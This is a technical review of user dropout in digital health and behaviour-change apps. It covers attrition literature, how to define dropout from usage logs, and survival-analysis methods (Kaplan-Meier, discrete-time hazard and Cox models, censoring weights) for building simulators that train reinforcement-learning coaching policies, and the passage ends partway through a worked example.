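# Simulating engagement decay and dropout in digital behavior-change interventions

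## Why users leave digital health programmes, and why a coaching policy must reckon with it

Digital behaviour-change interventions are programmes that people follow on a phone or website to walk more, quit smoking, eat differently or manage a condition such as diabetes or depression. Some teach a fixed set of lessons. Others include an automated coach that sends a suggestion, sets a goal or does nothing, depending on what the app has recorded about the user. These programmes are cheap to distribute and easy to quit, and a large share of users stop before the end. When a programme is open to anyone on the internet, nearly all of its users may stop early.

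### The law of attrition

Eysenbach (2005) named this pattern in *The Law of Attrition*. His law is an empirical observation that in any trial of an online health programme, a substantial proportion of participants stop using the programme or drop out of the trial. Of 1,161 users of a twelve-week web programme for panic disorder, 12 finished. When MoodGYM, a five-module course for depression, was open to casual visitors, 97 of 19,607 users finished. In a trial of the same course, 41 of 182 participants completed all five modules. Eysenbach attributed the difference to "push" factors, since research assistants contacted the trial's participants but not the casual visitors. That is probably part of the explanation, but people who agree to join a trial also differ from people who click on a link.

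Eysenbach also distinguished two events that are both commonly called "dropout". In this report, dropout (or exit) means that a user stops using the programme. Loss to follow-up means that a participant stops supplying outcome data, for instance by ignoring the final questionnaire. (Eysenbach calls the first "nonusage attrition" and the second, confusingly, "dropout attrition".) Either can happen without the other. For example, a person can use the app daily and ignore the questionnaires. Eysenbach guessed that loss to follow-up usually comes after dropout, because lost interest causes both.

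An attrition curve plots the share of enrolled users still active against time, or against modules completed. Eysenbach thought that its shape might give away the cause, and he described three shapes:

- Steady proportional loss, where the same fraction of the remaining users quits in every period. He called this curve logarithmic, because it becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale; "exponential decay" is the more usual name. It suggests that leaving is a chance event with no special moment. In a heart-failure programme that he cites, 16 patients were still using the system after one year, 8 after two and 4 after three.
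- A sigmoid curve, which starts flat, falls, and flattens again. Curiosity holds people at first, then many find that the programme does not meet their expectations, and a "hardcore" group remains.
- An L-shaped curve, which falls at once and then levels off. Here there is no plateau of curiosity, possibly because the programme enrolled many people whom it never suited.

These readings are conjectures, and he labelled his long table of factors behind leaving hypothetical too. The factors include inflated expectations, one-click sign-up, poor usability, workload, a rival website a few clicks away, no reminders, and no encouragement from a doctor. A coach controls several of these.

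Christensen and Mackinnon (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, replied that Eysenbach's list put too much weight on the system and too little on the user. Dropout should also depend on how ill people are, how far they live from other help and what they came for. A young person who does not recognise "lousy feelings" as depression may learn what they are from one module and need nothing more. It would be a mistake to count such people, called "e-attainers", as failures because they leave early. They also thought Eysenbach understated dropout in drug trials, since psychiatric trials commonly lose a third of their patients and some long relapse-prevention trials lose over 80%.

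In a reply also titled *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, Eysenbach (2006) agreed with much of this but rejected the charge that studying attrition means dwelling on the negative. He wrote that authors were hiding high attrition rates for fear that their papers would be turned down, and that they should state the rates in the abstract and model who leaves and why. When a trial finds no effect, readers need usage data to tell whether the programme did not work or nobody used it.

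The e-attainer argument matters to a coach because a user who leaves satisfied is not a loss, but there is little evidence on how common such users are. *Engagement, Acceptability, and Impact of a Parenting App to Support Infant Sleep* (2026) followed parents for a month and found that the share reporting regular use fell from 58.1% at seven days to 22.5% at thirty. The most common reason for stopping was forgetting about the app, and the least common was that the baby now slept. Although this is one survey of one app, and it misses people who stopped responding, it would be rash to assume that most silent users have achieved their goals.

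### How many leave now

Recent reviews give lower figures than 99%, mostly because they pool trials, and they usually count loss to follow-up. Boumparis, Studhalter and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing Adherence to Digital Lifestyle Interventions for Adolescents*, put the average loss at 16.9% over 108 comparisons. Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true rate of a new, similar study would plausibly fall, runs from 1.7% to 70.3%. For adults with fatty liver disease, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Attrition in Digital Self-Management Interventions*, found that 80% stayed to the end, with a prediction interval of 47% to 95%, and they rated the certainty of that figure as very low. They also cite earlier pooled estimates of 43% dropout from apps for chronic disease and 24.1% from trials of mental-health apps. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital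 Mental Health Interventions* (2026) gives a median loss to follow-up of about 18.4%, with individual studies ranging from 5.3% to 87%. These rates vary too much to give a simulator a single standard dropout rate.

Comparing dropout between trial arms is more informative, because it bears on whether the programme itself drives people away. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (2026), which covers 169 trials, reports dropout of 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups. *Psychological eHealth Interventions for Patients With Cardiovascular Diseases* (2025) reports medians of 19% and 8% in heart patients, and *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (2025) reports higher dropout in the treatment arm for most of the disorders it covers. But the two rates were almost equal among users of illicit drugs, at 28.2%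 and 27.8%, in *Prevalence of Dropout and Influencing Factors in Digital Psychosocial Intervention Trials* (2025). Many comparison groups are also made up of people waiting for the app, who have a reason to stay in touch. The gap therefore only suggests that the programme imposes a burden.

Use of a programme declines faster than these numbers imply. The adolescents whom Boumparis and colleagues reviewed completed on average 55.2% of a programme's components, although only about a sixth of participants left the studies. In one liver programme that Pang and colleagues describe, users were active 6.8 days a week during the coached phase and 2.38 days a week during the six-month maintenance phase that followed. By contrast, *A digital health program enhances walking capacity and health status* (2026) reports that 59 of 76 patients with narrowed leg arteries stayed active in all twelve weeks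 of a programme to improve their walking. Two decades after Eysenbach asked trials to report attrition, many still do not, including most of those in *Evaluating Effectiveness of mHealth Apps for Older Adults With Diabetes* (2025).

In the few studies where researchers asked users why they left, Pang and colleagues found that illness, work and family were more common reasons than lost interest. They also found a design fault in one programme, which withheld human coaching until users had finished all the educational modules. The people who engaged least, and were nearest to leaving, therefore got no coaching.

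### The vocabulary of a learning coach

Suppose an app coaches people to walk more over twelve weeks. Each morning it can send a walking suggestion, set a step goal or send nothing. The *state* is what the app has on record about the user that morning: yesterday's steps, the number of messages in the past week and the days since the user last opened the app. The *action* is the choice the app makes. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as the day's steps above the user's usual count. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, possibly with some randomness. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy that collects a lot of reward over time.

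The total that such a method tries to raise is the *return*. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the first day's reward, R₂ the second day's, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a thousand extra steps tomorrow are worth 900 today, and a thousand extra steps in ten days' time are worth about 350. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give a reading of γ that suits this subject well: it is the probability that the process continues to the next decision at all. On that reading the policy looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) decisions, which for 0.9 is ten mornings. But the stopping in this picture is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the user's state or the coach's choices, and real users do not leave like that.

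A *Markov decision process* is a set of states, actions and rewards in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Whether a coaching problem meets this condition depends on what the state includes. If the walking coach's state included only yesterday's steps, the condition would fail, because someone who has had seven messages in a week will probably respond to the next one differently from someone who has had none. Adding the message count to the state partly fixes this. In principle the whole history can serve as the state, as Gazi and colleagues point out, but it is usually far too large to learn from.

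A *contextual bandit* is a learner that picks the action with the best immediate reward and ignores any effect on later states. According to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), most systems deployed in digital health so far are contextual bandits, though some adjust the state or the reward to allow for later effects. A plain bandit would score a message that adds 200 steps today as a success, even if it annoyed the walker into deleting the app on Friday.

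### Hazard, survival and censoring

The words for leaving come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medicine uses for time until death. The *hazard* is the probability that a user who is still active leaves in the next period. If 100 people start the walking programme and 10 leave in the first week, the hazard that week is 10%. If 9 of the remaining 90 leave in the second week, it is 10% again, although fewer people went. The *survival curve* is the share still active after each period, which makes it the attrition curve under another name, and it follows from the hazards by multiplication:

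S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

where hₜ is the hazard in week t. At a constant 10% a week, 28 of the 100 walkers are left after twelve weeks, and half have gone before the end of week seven. (Eysenbach proposed reporting that halfway time as a "usage half-life".) His MoodGYM curves are nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so a single hazard describes each of them tolerably: about 65% per module for casual visitors and 26% for trial participants.

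In these terms, a sigmoid curve has a hazard that starts low, rises and then falls, while an L-shaped curve has one that starts high and drops. A falling hazard may mean that people become less likely to quit as they settle in, or only that those most likely to quit leave first. Suppose half the walkers have a 40% chance of quitting each week, the other half have a 2% chance, and these rates never change. The hazard for the whole group starts at 21% and falls to about 7% by week five because most of the first half has left. A coach would need to respond differently to these two causes, but the curve alone is not enough to tell them apart.

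*Right-censoring* occurs when the record ends before the user leaves. *Engagement and predictors of use of a smartphone app for migraine self-management* (2025) tracked 238 people for 24 weeks; 201 were still active at week 12 and 161 at week 24. The exit times of those 161 are known only to fall after week 24. Discarding them would leave a sample made up entirely of people who left, and treating week 24 as their exit would invent 161 departures. Hazard models instead use the fact that they stayed for 24 weeks. Computing the hazard also accounts for the shrinking number of users. The app lost 37 of 238 people in the first twelve weeks and 40 of the remaining 201 in the next twelve, so the number leaving was nearly level but the hazard rose from 15.5% to 19.9%.

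### Why simulated users come first

Reinforcement learning needs far more trial and error than a health trial allows. *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024), which presents a simulated walking coach, explains that real studies follow people for weeks or months and allow only a handful of interactions a day. Learning algorithms trained on the simulator used 1,500 episodes per run, where an episode is one simulated person's passage through the programme. By contrast, Liu and colleagues plan to start ADAPT, a trial for cardiac-rehabilitation patients, in autumn 2026. About 75 participants will receive activity suggestions from a learned policy for 36 weeks, with two decisions a day from Monday to Saturday, or at most 432 decisions per person. Because the system learns a separate policy for each participant, each policy has only one episode to learn from.

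Mistakes are also more serious with real people. A learning algorithm has to try actions that may turn out badly, and Gazi and colleagues warn that a badly served user may remove the app, so the algorithm can learn nothing more from that person. Developers therefore test candidate algorithms on simulated users first. Trella (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, calls simulation environments a crucial tool for this, and describes the design of Oralytics, which sends messages to improve tooth-brushing. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, built synthetic patients from the data of a trial on sitting less at work. In their model, a recommendation can tire a patient whether or not the patient follows it, and following it can either tire the patient further or build a habit. A short-sighted policy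 did well enough for some simulated patients, but others benefited from planning ahead. In the worst cases, the planning algorithm's shortfall from the best achievable result was between a third and a half of its nearest rival's.

The simulator therefore has to determine how much reward a policy loses when a user leaves. In Karine and Marlin's version, a message that does not fit the user's situation raises a "disengagement risk", and once the risk passes a threshold, the episode ends and every later reward is zero. This gives a policy a reason to hold back messages. If simulated users could never leave, the same training might well favour more messages. If the reward were an average over active users, losing an unresponsive user would raise it.

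The data behind a simulator can have the same gap. In the simulator Liu and colleagues built for ADAPT, suggestions can become a burden, making the app seem less useful and people less likely to answer surveys or wear the tracker. They fitted it to data from an earlier twelve-week trial, starting with the 43 participants who had completed the active phase. They then removed eight who didn't meet their requirements for tracker and survey data, and seven whose feelings about exercise were already near the top of the scale. The remaining 28 all stayed for the full twelve weeks, so the data contain no example of anyone leaving, yet the simulator has to represent 36 weeks.

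## Deciding from usage logs when a user counts as gone

Most other datasets do include people who left, and a modeller first has to decide when each of them did. An app's log records when people opened a page, entered a meal or answered a message, but rarely when they quit. The modeller has to infer that from a lack of activity, and any hazard model fitted afterwards depends on the inference.

Modellers make some inferences from usage logs before they define dropout. *Characterizing Behavioral Engagement in Smartphone Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, for example, defines a session as a run of actions less than five minutes apart. Modellers then usually reduce sessions to active days or active weeks. Weeks are easier to work with but can hide long gaps. Someone who opens the app on a Monday and not again until the Sunday of the following week counts as active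 in both weeks, despite twelve days of inactivity in between.

### Four possible rules

A *gap rule* counts a user as gone after a fixed number of days without activity, and usually dates the exit to the start of that gap. A *last-use rule* dates the exit to the last day with any recorded activity. A single stray visit can greatly change the exit date under the last-use rule, although the rule seems to avoid an arbitrary number. Böhm, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Evidence of User Engagement With Mobile Health for Diabetes Management*, applied both rules to 9,051 users of a diabetes app over 180 days. The average time from first to last use was 58.6 days, while the average time to the first gap of more than 28 days was 40.0 days. The difference comes from people who stopped using the app for more than 28 days and then returned.

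Uninstalling an app comes closest to an explicit decision to quit, but researchers often have to infer it too. *The Use and Effects of an App-Based Physical Activity Intervention "Active2Gether"* (2020) reports that for 5 of 24 users, the system prepared a message but never sent it, which could mean that they had removed the app. Many people also lose interest in an app but leave it on their phones, so relying on uninstalls misses many dropouts and dates others too late.

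Counting users as gone if they don't finish the modules works for a course with fixed contents. This rule can show where in the course people stop. Christensen and Mackinnon found that hardly anyone continued past the third module of MoodGYM, even among people whose clinicians had made it part of their treatment. But the rule doesn't give the date a user left, and it can't be applied to a coaching app that suggests a walk every morning, because there is no last module. For coaching apps, the practical choice is between a gap rule and a last-use rule.

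### Five missed entries, or the last day of use

Springer, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Self-Affirmation to Improve Behavior Change*, used a gap rule. For 28 days, 127 people reported in an app whether they had eaten five servings of fruit and vegetables. Some also did short self-affirmation exercises, reflecting on their own values, to test whether this kept people in the app. The researchers counted five missed daily entries in a row as dropout and dated the exit to the first missed day. They treated everyone else as right-censored at the end of the study.

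The researchers derived the five-day threshold from the data by comparing each participant's longest run of missed days with the total number of entries that person made. The totals varied little among people whose longest run was one to four days, and most of them finished the study. At around five days the totals began to vary widely, which the researchers took as a sign that some of these people were not coming back. They likened the method to the scree test, in which a statistician plots the importance of successive factors and looks for the bend in the curve.

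This is better than choosing a number arbitrarily, although counting how many people resumed after five missed days would have been more direct. The threshold may also be specific to this study. Participants could earn up to $50 and had to complete 20 of the 28 daily entries for full payment, which gave them a financial reason to keep their breaks short. Users who aren't paid might well stop for a week and still intend to return. The exercises had no detectable effect on dropout, though Springer and colleagues caution that their definition of dropout was conservative.

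Maenhout, Peuters and colleagues (2022), in *Nonusage Attrition of Adolescents in an mHealth Promotion Intervention*, used the last day of use. They gave 186 Flemish pupils aged 12 to 15 an app called #LIFEGOALS, which promoted sleep, exercise and breakfast, for twelve weeks. The exit time was the number of days from installation to the last recorded activity, and pupils still using the app when the twelve weeks ended counted as censored. There were only eight of those. Of the other 178, 56 never opened the app after the day they installed it, and the median exit time for the whole group was ten days. (Both studies drew their attrition curves with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which allows for censored users.)

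The study also shows how a last-use rule can go wrong. Pupils who had not used the app for three weeks received a questionnaire asking why they had stopped, and the log showed that many of them briefly opened the app that day. For example, a pupil might use the app only on day 1, then open it briefly when the questionnaire arrived on day 23. That pupil would count as staying for 23 days under the last-use rule, but as leaving on day 2 under a 14-day gap rule. A coach that sends reminders will often cause such visits, so a last-use rule can make it seem to have kept people who had in fact gone.

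### How long a silence should count

The measured dropout rate depends heavily on how long a gap in use counts as dropout. In *User Engagement and Attrition in an App-Based Physical Activity Intervention*, Edney, Ryan and colleagues (2019) applied two rules to the same 100-day log. Under a 30-day rule, 31.9% of users dropped out of a version of the app with game features and 39.4% dropped out of a plain version. Under a 14-day rule, the figures were 48.9% and 58.7%. The difference between versions was not statistically significant under either rule, so the choice of rule hardly mattered for comparing them, but it would matter for a simulator because how long simulated users stay depends on the dropout rate.

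A good way to choose the threshold is to check how often people return after different periods of inactivity. Pedersen, Mansourvar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Dropouts From an Electronic Health Platform for Lifestyle Interventions*, chose four weeks because fewer than 5% of 2,684 Danish patients became active again after being inactive that long. That percentage is of all patients, including those who were never inactive for four weeks, so the return rate among those who were must be higher. Matsumoto, Mineharu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting measurement continuity in home blood pressure monitoring using machine learning*, also chose four weeks. Among the 295,758 users of a Japanese blood-pressure app in their data, about 80% of those inactive for 28 days stayed inactive for at least another 180 days.

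The same threshold would have been a poor choice for the Norwegian cancer survivors in Fosstveit, Vistad and colleagues (2026), *Long-Term Engagement With a Physical Activity App Among Gynecologic Cancer Survivors*. More than half returned after gaps of up to seven weeks, and 27.7% returned after gaps of thirteen weeks or longer. Only 8 of the 294 who logged any activity did so every week of the year.

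This contrast arises partly because the studies defined a return differently. Matsumoto and colleagues required at least one measurement a week for four consecutive weeks, whereas Fosstveit and colleagues accepted a single new entry. The Norwegian participants also had regular appointments where a nurse reviewed their logged activity with them, which gave them a good reason to start logging again. A modeller should therefore compute return rates from the app's own log where possible, and state what counted as a return.

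### A nine-day holiday under two rules

Suppose a walking app has 84 days of data. One user opens it daily through day 21, not at all during a holiday from day 22 to day 30, then daily from day 31 to day 60 and never again. If users count as gone after 5 consecutive days without opening the app, she left on day 22, but if the threshold is 14 days, the holiday is too short to count and she left on day 61.

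Suppose 80 walkers are still active at the start of week 4. During that week, four stop for good and eight, including her, go on the same nine-day holiday. For simplicity, assume that all eight come back and then quit in week 9, and that nobody else leaves in between.

| | 5-day rule | 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Her exit | day 22 | day 61 |
| Hazard in week 4 | 12 of 80, or 15% | 4 of 80, or 5% |
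| Hazard in week 9 | 0 of 68, or 0% | 8 of 76, or 10.5% |

The people and their behaviour are identical in both columns. If the coach had raised everyone's step goals in week 3, a modeller using the 5-day rule might conclude that the higher goals drove twelve people away, even though eight of them were only temporarily away at the beach. The same modeller would also miss whatever happened in week 9. But a longer gap is not always safer. If the eight had quit on day 22 and opened the app once by accident on day 31, the 14-day rule would have missed their exit, which the 5-day rule would have caught.

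Analysts also have to choose whether to date the exit to the first silent day or to the day when the silence becomes long enough to count as dropout. For a user who last visited on day 60, a 14-day rule gives day 61 or day 74. Day 61 is the better estimate of when she left, but nobody could have known that day that she had. A simulator can end her use on day 61, but it should show the simulated coach only the number of days since her last visit.

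### The waiting period before the end of the data

A gap rule cannot classify someone whose last use comes just before the data end. If a walker last opens the app on day 78 and the log ends six days later, those six days could be another holiday or the start of a permanent absence. A last-use rule with no further condition would count her as gone. It would also count a person who opens the app every Sunday as gone if the data ended on a Friday.

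*Engagement and Nonusage Attrition With a Free Physical Activity Promotion Program* (2015), a study of the Australian programme 10,000 Steps, records an exit only when at least 14 days lie between a user's last entry and the end of observation. This rule prevents false exits, but it misses real ones near the end of observation. In the walking example, a silence must begin by day 71 to last 14 days by day 84. If the modeller treats everyone without a confirmed exit as active until day 84, the hazard after day 71 is necessarily zero. Censoring users whose status is unclear at their last visit doesn't help much, because it removes them from the count just when many of them are leaving.

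The cleaner solution is to end the analysis at day 71 and use the remaining thirteen days only to determine who had gone silent by then. This shortens the analysis by almost two weeks, and a 30-day rule would shorten it by more than four.

Published studies often skip this step. In the self-affirmation study, users who went silent after day 24 could not reach five days of inactivity by day 28, so the attrition curve has to be flat at the end. In the study by Edney and colleagues, someone who quit for good on day 80 of 100 counted as a dropout under the 14-day rule but not under the 30-day rule. Some of the difference between the study's two sets of figures therefore comes from users who really did leave, but too late to meet the 30-day rule.

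When people join an app on different dates, the newest users are the most likely to be misclassified. Pedersen and colleagues removed patients who had been on the platform for less than 14 days or had received fewer than three pieces of advice from their coach, partly because nobody could tell whether they had dropped out. Böhm and colleagues kept only users they could observe for a full 180 days. This gives everyone equal follow-up, but under their 28-day rule, someone who quit on day 160 still counts as staying to day 180.

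### Users who come back

The simplest way to code a returning user is to allow one exit per person and ignore any later activity. This may be good enough for a short programme from which few people return, but it would discard much of the data in *Long-term usage of a commercial mHealth app* (Lau, Mitchell and Faulkner, 2022). For a year, the researchers followed 41,207 users of Carrot Rewards, a Canadian app that gave loyalty points for walking. They defined a break as at least two weeks in a row without recorded steps. Of the 28,271 people who took a first break, 58% came back, after a median of 15 weeks. The median was 11 weeks in British Columbia and 32 in Newfoundland and Labrador, which Lau and colleagues attributed to the longer winter there.

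They coded the data as repeated *spells*, meaning alternating periods of use and non-use, and fitted one model to the time until the first break and another to the time until return. This keeps the later use in the data and lets the modeller test whether the factors that make people pause also keep them away. However, one person can contribute several spells, which are not independent. In *Chatbot to Support the Mental Health Needs of Pregnant and Postpartum Women* (2025), 69 users returned after at least a week of inactivity, 28 of them three times or more. Treating each spell as a new person would make the model's estimates look more precise than they are.

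Another option is to add a *dormant* state between active and gone. A user becomes dormant after, say, a week of silence, and then either returns to the active state or stays away long enough to count as gone. This suits a coach that can message silent users, because those messages can only be useful if users can return. It requires two thresholds instead of one, and enough observed returns to estimate their probability. With a few dozen users and a handful of returns, a single exit after a fairly long gap is probably easier to justify.

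### What the log leaves out

A wearable tracker can keep sending data after its owner has abandoned the app. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* (2023) describes a multi-country depression study in which many participants who answered fewer surveys kept supplying Fitbit data for much longer. If any incoming data counted as activity, those people would appear to be engaged. The Carrot Rewards app had a related problem because it fetched the previous 14 days of steps each time a user opened it. Someone who opened it once every two weeks has an unbroken record, and someone who stayed away for three weeks has only one week missing, which is too short to count as a break.

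A user can also be counted as gone while still using the app. Fosstveit and colleagues note that gaps in their step data may mean that the participant was not wearing the tracker or that it failed to synchronise. For a coaching policy, the sensible measure of activity is evidence that the user can still receive the coaching, such as opening the app or responding to a message. The tracker data are still worth keeping, because a person who has deleted the app but still wears the tracker has dropped out without being lost to follow-up, and their steps show what happens when coaching stops.

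Logs also seldom show why someone stopped, so e-attainers look like everyone else who left. *Validation of a patient-based strategy for ambulatory monitoring of oncological pain* (2026) describes 16 cancer patients who enrolled but never entered any data. When contacted, five said their symptoms were under control, while eight had not understood how to use the app. Of the 20 patients who stopped after more than twelve weeks, 16 had died. In the #LIFEGOALS study, 16 of the 44 pupils who answered the questionnaire thought they already lived healthily enough. They may have been wrong, since 169 of the 186 pupils fell short of the recommended daily exercise. When a user is known to have reached a goal, finished the course or died, the modeller should give that ending its own code instead of recording it as dropout.

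## Fitting hazard models when some users have not yet left

Some users have no exit date because they had not left when the record ended. Suppose ten people start a walking programme, and the modeller wants to know what share of users stay for three weeks. Two leave in week 1 and one leaves in week 2. Two others joined late, so the data cover only their first two weeks, and both are still active when the record ends. Of the remaining five, one leaves in week 3.

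### Three estimates from the same ten users

The difficulty is that nobody knows what the two late joiners did in week 3. If the modeller deletes them, four of eight users are still active, or 0.50. If the modeller counts them as leavers, four of ten are still active, or 0.40. The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* uses each person for as long as their record lasts. It takes each week's hazard from the people who were active and under observation when the week began, and multiplies the chances of staying:

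S(3) = (1 − 2/10)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/5) = 0.56

This is the survival formula from the first section, with each week's hazard estimated as dⱼ/nⱼ, where dⱼ users leave in week j out of nⱼ who were at risk of leaving.

The denominators of 10 and 8 include the late joiners because they were present and could have left, but the 5 does not include them.

*On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (2025) explains why deleting the censored users gives too low an answer. The longer people stay, the more likely the record is to end before they leave, so a sample without censored people has too many early leavers. Counting the two late joiners as leavers also gives a wrong estimate, but it is useful as a worst case, with a share of 0.40. In the best case both stayed and the share is 0.60, so the true share for these ten people must lie between these values. When only a few users are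 censored, this range is narrow and worth reporting.

The *usage half-life* is the point where the survival curve reaches 0.5. Eysenbach wrote it as t50 and suggested t25 or t10, the times by which 25% or 10% have left, for programmes that lose people slowly. With a constant hazard h the half-life is

t50 = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

which gives 3.1 weeks for a weekly hazard of 20%. In the walking example the Kaplan-Meier curve is still above one half after three weeks, so the data do not contain the half-life, although deleting the late joiners would have put it at exactly three weeks. The migraine app from the first section is in the same position. About a third of its users had left by week 24, so it has a t25 but no t50. Even where the curve does cross one half, the estimate can be loose. For the 186 pupils in the #LIFEGOALS study, Maenhout and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 7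 to 17 days around their median of ten.

### One row for each person-week

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes a whole group, but a simulator needs the hazard of a particular user in a particular week. The usual way to get it is to give each user one row for every week they began as an active user, marked 1 if they left that week and 0 if they did not. *Geographic remoteness, area-level socioeconomic disadvantage and inequalities in colorectal cancer survival* uses this coding with years instead of weeks. A patient who dies in the third year is coded (0, 0, 1), and one whose record ends after three years is coded (0, 0, 0). The ten walkers become 23 rows, four of them marked 1. Each late joiner has two rows, both marked 0.

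The modeller then fits an ordinary logistic regression to the rows:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = aⱼ + b·x + g·z

Here h is the user's hazard in week j, aⱼ is a separate constant for each week, x is a fixed trait, such as age at enrolment, and z varies from week to week, such as the number of days the user opened the app in the previous week. Without x and z, the regression gives the hazards 20%, 12.5% and 20%, and therefore the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.56. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* presents the two methods as alternative estimators of the same hazards.

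It may look suspicious that one person fills several rows, as if the method counted the same evidence repeatedly. But the likelihood of the data, which is the probability of what happened under given hazards, splits into exactly these rows. Someone who leaves in week 3 contributes

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃

and a late joiner censored after week 2 contributes

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)

Each factor is the probability of one row's outcome, given that the user was still active when that week began. Fitting the regression means choosing the coefficients that maximize the product of these factors.

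Each week, a simulator can use this model to compute a user's hazard, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and end the user's participation if the number is below the hazard. Suppose the fitted log-odds of leaving in week 4 are −0.7 − 0.3z, where z is the number of active days in week 3. A walker with five active days has log-odds of −2.2, or a hazard of 10%. With one active day, the log-odds are −1.0 and the hazard is 27%.

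The length of the period is a practical choice. *Comparing multilevel and Bayesian spatial random effects survival models*, another study of cancer survival, used yearly rows because monthly or daily rows would have made the data 12 to 300 times larger. Size is less of a problem for an app. Weekly rows for a year of the 41,207 Carrot Rewards users would come to about two million at most, which an ordinary computer can handle. But if a coach acts every morning, the simulator needs daily hazards. A weekly hazard of 10% corresponds to a daily hazard of about 1.5% if users are equally likely to leave on any day. A modeller with few departures can replace the separate constants aⱼ with a smooth function of time, since a week in which nobody left would otherwise get a hazard of zero.

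### Predictors that already contain the outcome

Every predictor in a row has to be known before that row's week begins. If the modeller counts active days in the same week, someone who quits on Tuesday will have a low count because they quit, and low use will appear to predict leaving.

This mistake is easy to make with early engagement. Maenhout and colleagues used the minutes each pupil spent in parts of the app during the first week to predict when they left. Each extra minute with the goal-setting and self-monitoring tools was associated with about a 10% lower hazard of leaving. But 82 of the 186 pupils stopped using the app within that first week, and a pupil who left on day 1 could not add minutes on days 2 to 7. Leaving early therefore creates some of the association by limiting the minutes, so the result only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that time spent with these tools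 may prevent pupils from leaving. A better analysis would start follow-up on day 8 with the pupils still active, or update the minutes daily.

Li, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Associated With Dropout of Participants*, followed 2,920 caregivers who used a Chinese app about child safety. They used a logistic regression rather than a hazard model, with one row per person, to predict who was lost to follow-up over six months. This is reasonable because everyone had the same six months, but it gives a simulator no exit times and would not work for an app that people join on different dates. The study also averaged each person's engagement up to their last login, so the measurement period depended on when they stopped using the app.

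Predictors that change over time raise a further problem, which Fader and Hardie (2007) pointed out in *How to Project Customer Retention* for businesses that want to forecast how long subscribers will stay. A model that needs next month's logins cannot forecast next month's departures, because those logins haven't happened yet. A simulator avoids this by generating the logins itself, but errors in those logins carry over into the simulated departures, so users who open the app too often will also stay too long.

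### Cox regression

Most studies of app attrition that go beyond Kaplan-Meier use the *Cox proportional hazards model*:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(b·x + g·z(t))

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape over time, and the predictors multiply it. Whenever someone leaves, the method compares that person's current predictor values with those of everyone still active, so it can estimate b and g without estimating h₀. In the fruit-and-vegetable study by Springer and colleagues, participants rated their fear after reading about the dangers of a poor diet, and the coefficient for fear was 0.17. Since exp(0.17) is 1.19, each extra point of fear was associated with a 19% higher hazard of leaving. Fear was the only clear predictor among seven coefficients in a sample of 127, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds it into a simulated user.

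A Cox model leaves the baseline hazard unspecified, which is a drawback for a simulator. Software can estimate the baseline afterwards as a step function, but by then the modeller has done most of the work of fitting a weekly discrete-time model. The two approaches usually agree, and *Comparing multilevel and Bayesian spatial random effects survival models* reports that several studies have found comparable estimates from them.

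A modeller who wants a Cox-style hazard ratio from weekly rows can replace the logistic function with the *complementary log-log* link. In that version, which *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* sets out, a user with hazard ratio r has the weekly hazard

h = 1 − (1 − h₀)ʳ

When the baseline probability of dropping out in a given week is 10%, a hazard ratio of 2 raises it to 19% and an odds ratio of 2 in the logistic model raises it to 18%, a difference that hardly matters. When the baseline is 50%, the results are 75% and 67%. Some programmes lose half their users in a week, and for these it would be a mistake to use a published hazard ratio as an odds ratio in a logistic simulator.

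Eysenbach's method for comparing two attrition curves amounts to a hazard ratio. He proposed dividing the logarithm of one group's remaining share by the logarithm of the other's, because the result stays the same over time if both groups lose a steady proportion of their remaining users. It also stays the same if the hazards rise and fall, as long as they remain proportional to each other. He cites a trial in which 74.7% of the MoodGYM group and 89.3% of the control group were still in the study after six weeks. The ratio ln 0.747 / ln 0.893 is about 2.6, so MoodGYM users were lost to follow-up at roughly 2.6 times the rate of the control group. The difference of 14.6 percentage points is harder to apply to a trial of another length.

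### When the censored differ from those who stay

All of these methods assume that censored users would have gone on to leave at the same rate as users who are still under observation and look the same in the data. This assumption is usually safe when the record ends because the study does. The late joiners were censored because of when they joined, which is probably unrelated to how much they like walking. The two could be related if the early users were volunteers and the late ones came from a television advertisement. Adding enrolment date to the regression would correct for much of this, provided that the early weeks of the two groups can be compared.

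Censoring is *informative* when it is associated with a higher or lower chance of leaving. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (2026) gives the example of patients whose drug is not working well. They are more likely both to stop the drug and to move to another hospital, where they can no longer be followed in the study. The equivalent in an app is a half-hearted user who withdraws permission to share data. *A survival guide* recommends checking which factors predict the loss of records and whether they also predict stopping.

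If they do, *inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* can help. Each user still under observation is weighted by one divided by their probability of still being observed, so that they also represent similar users whose records have ended. Suppose 100 walkers are active at the end of week 4, and 60 use the app regularly and 40 occasionally. Then 10 regular users and 20 occasional users withdraw permission to share their data. In week 5, 5 of the 50 regular users still under observation leave, as do 8 of the 20 occasional users.

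| | Regular users | Occasional users | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active after week 4 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Still under observation | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Leave in week 5 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Weight | 60/50 = 1.2 | 40/20 = 2 | |
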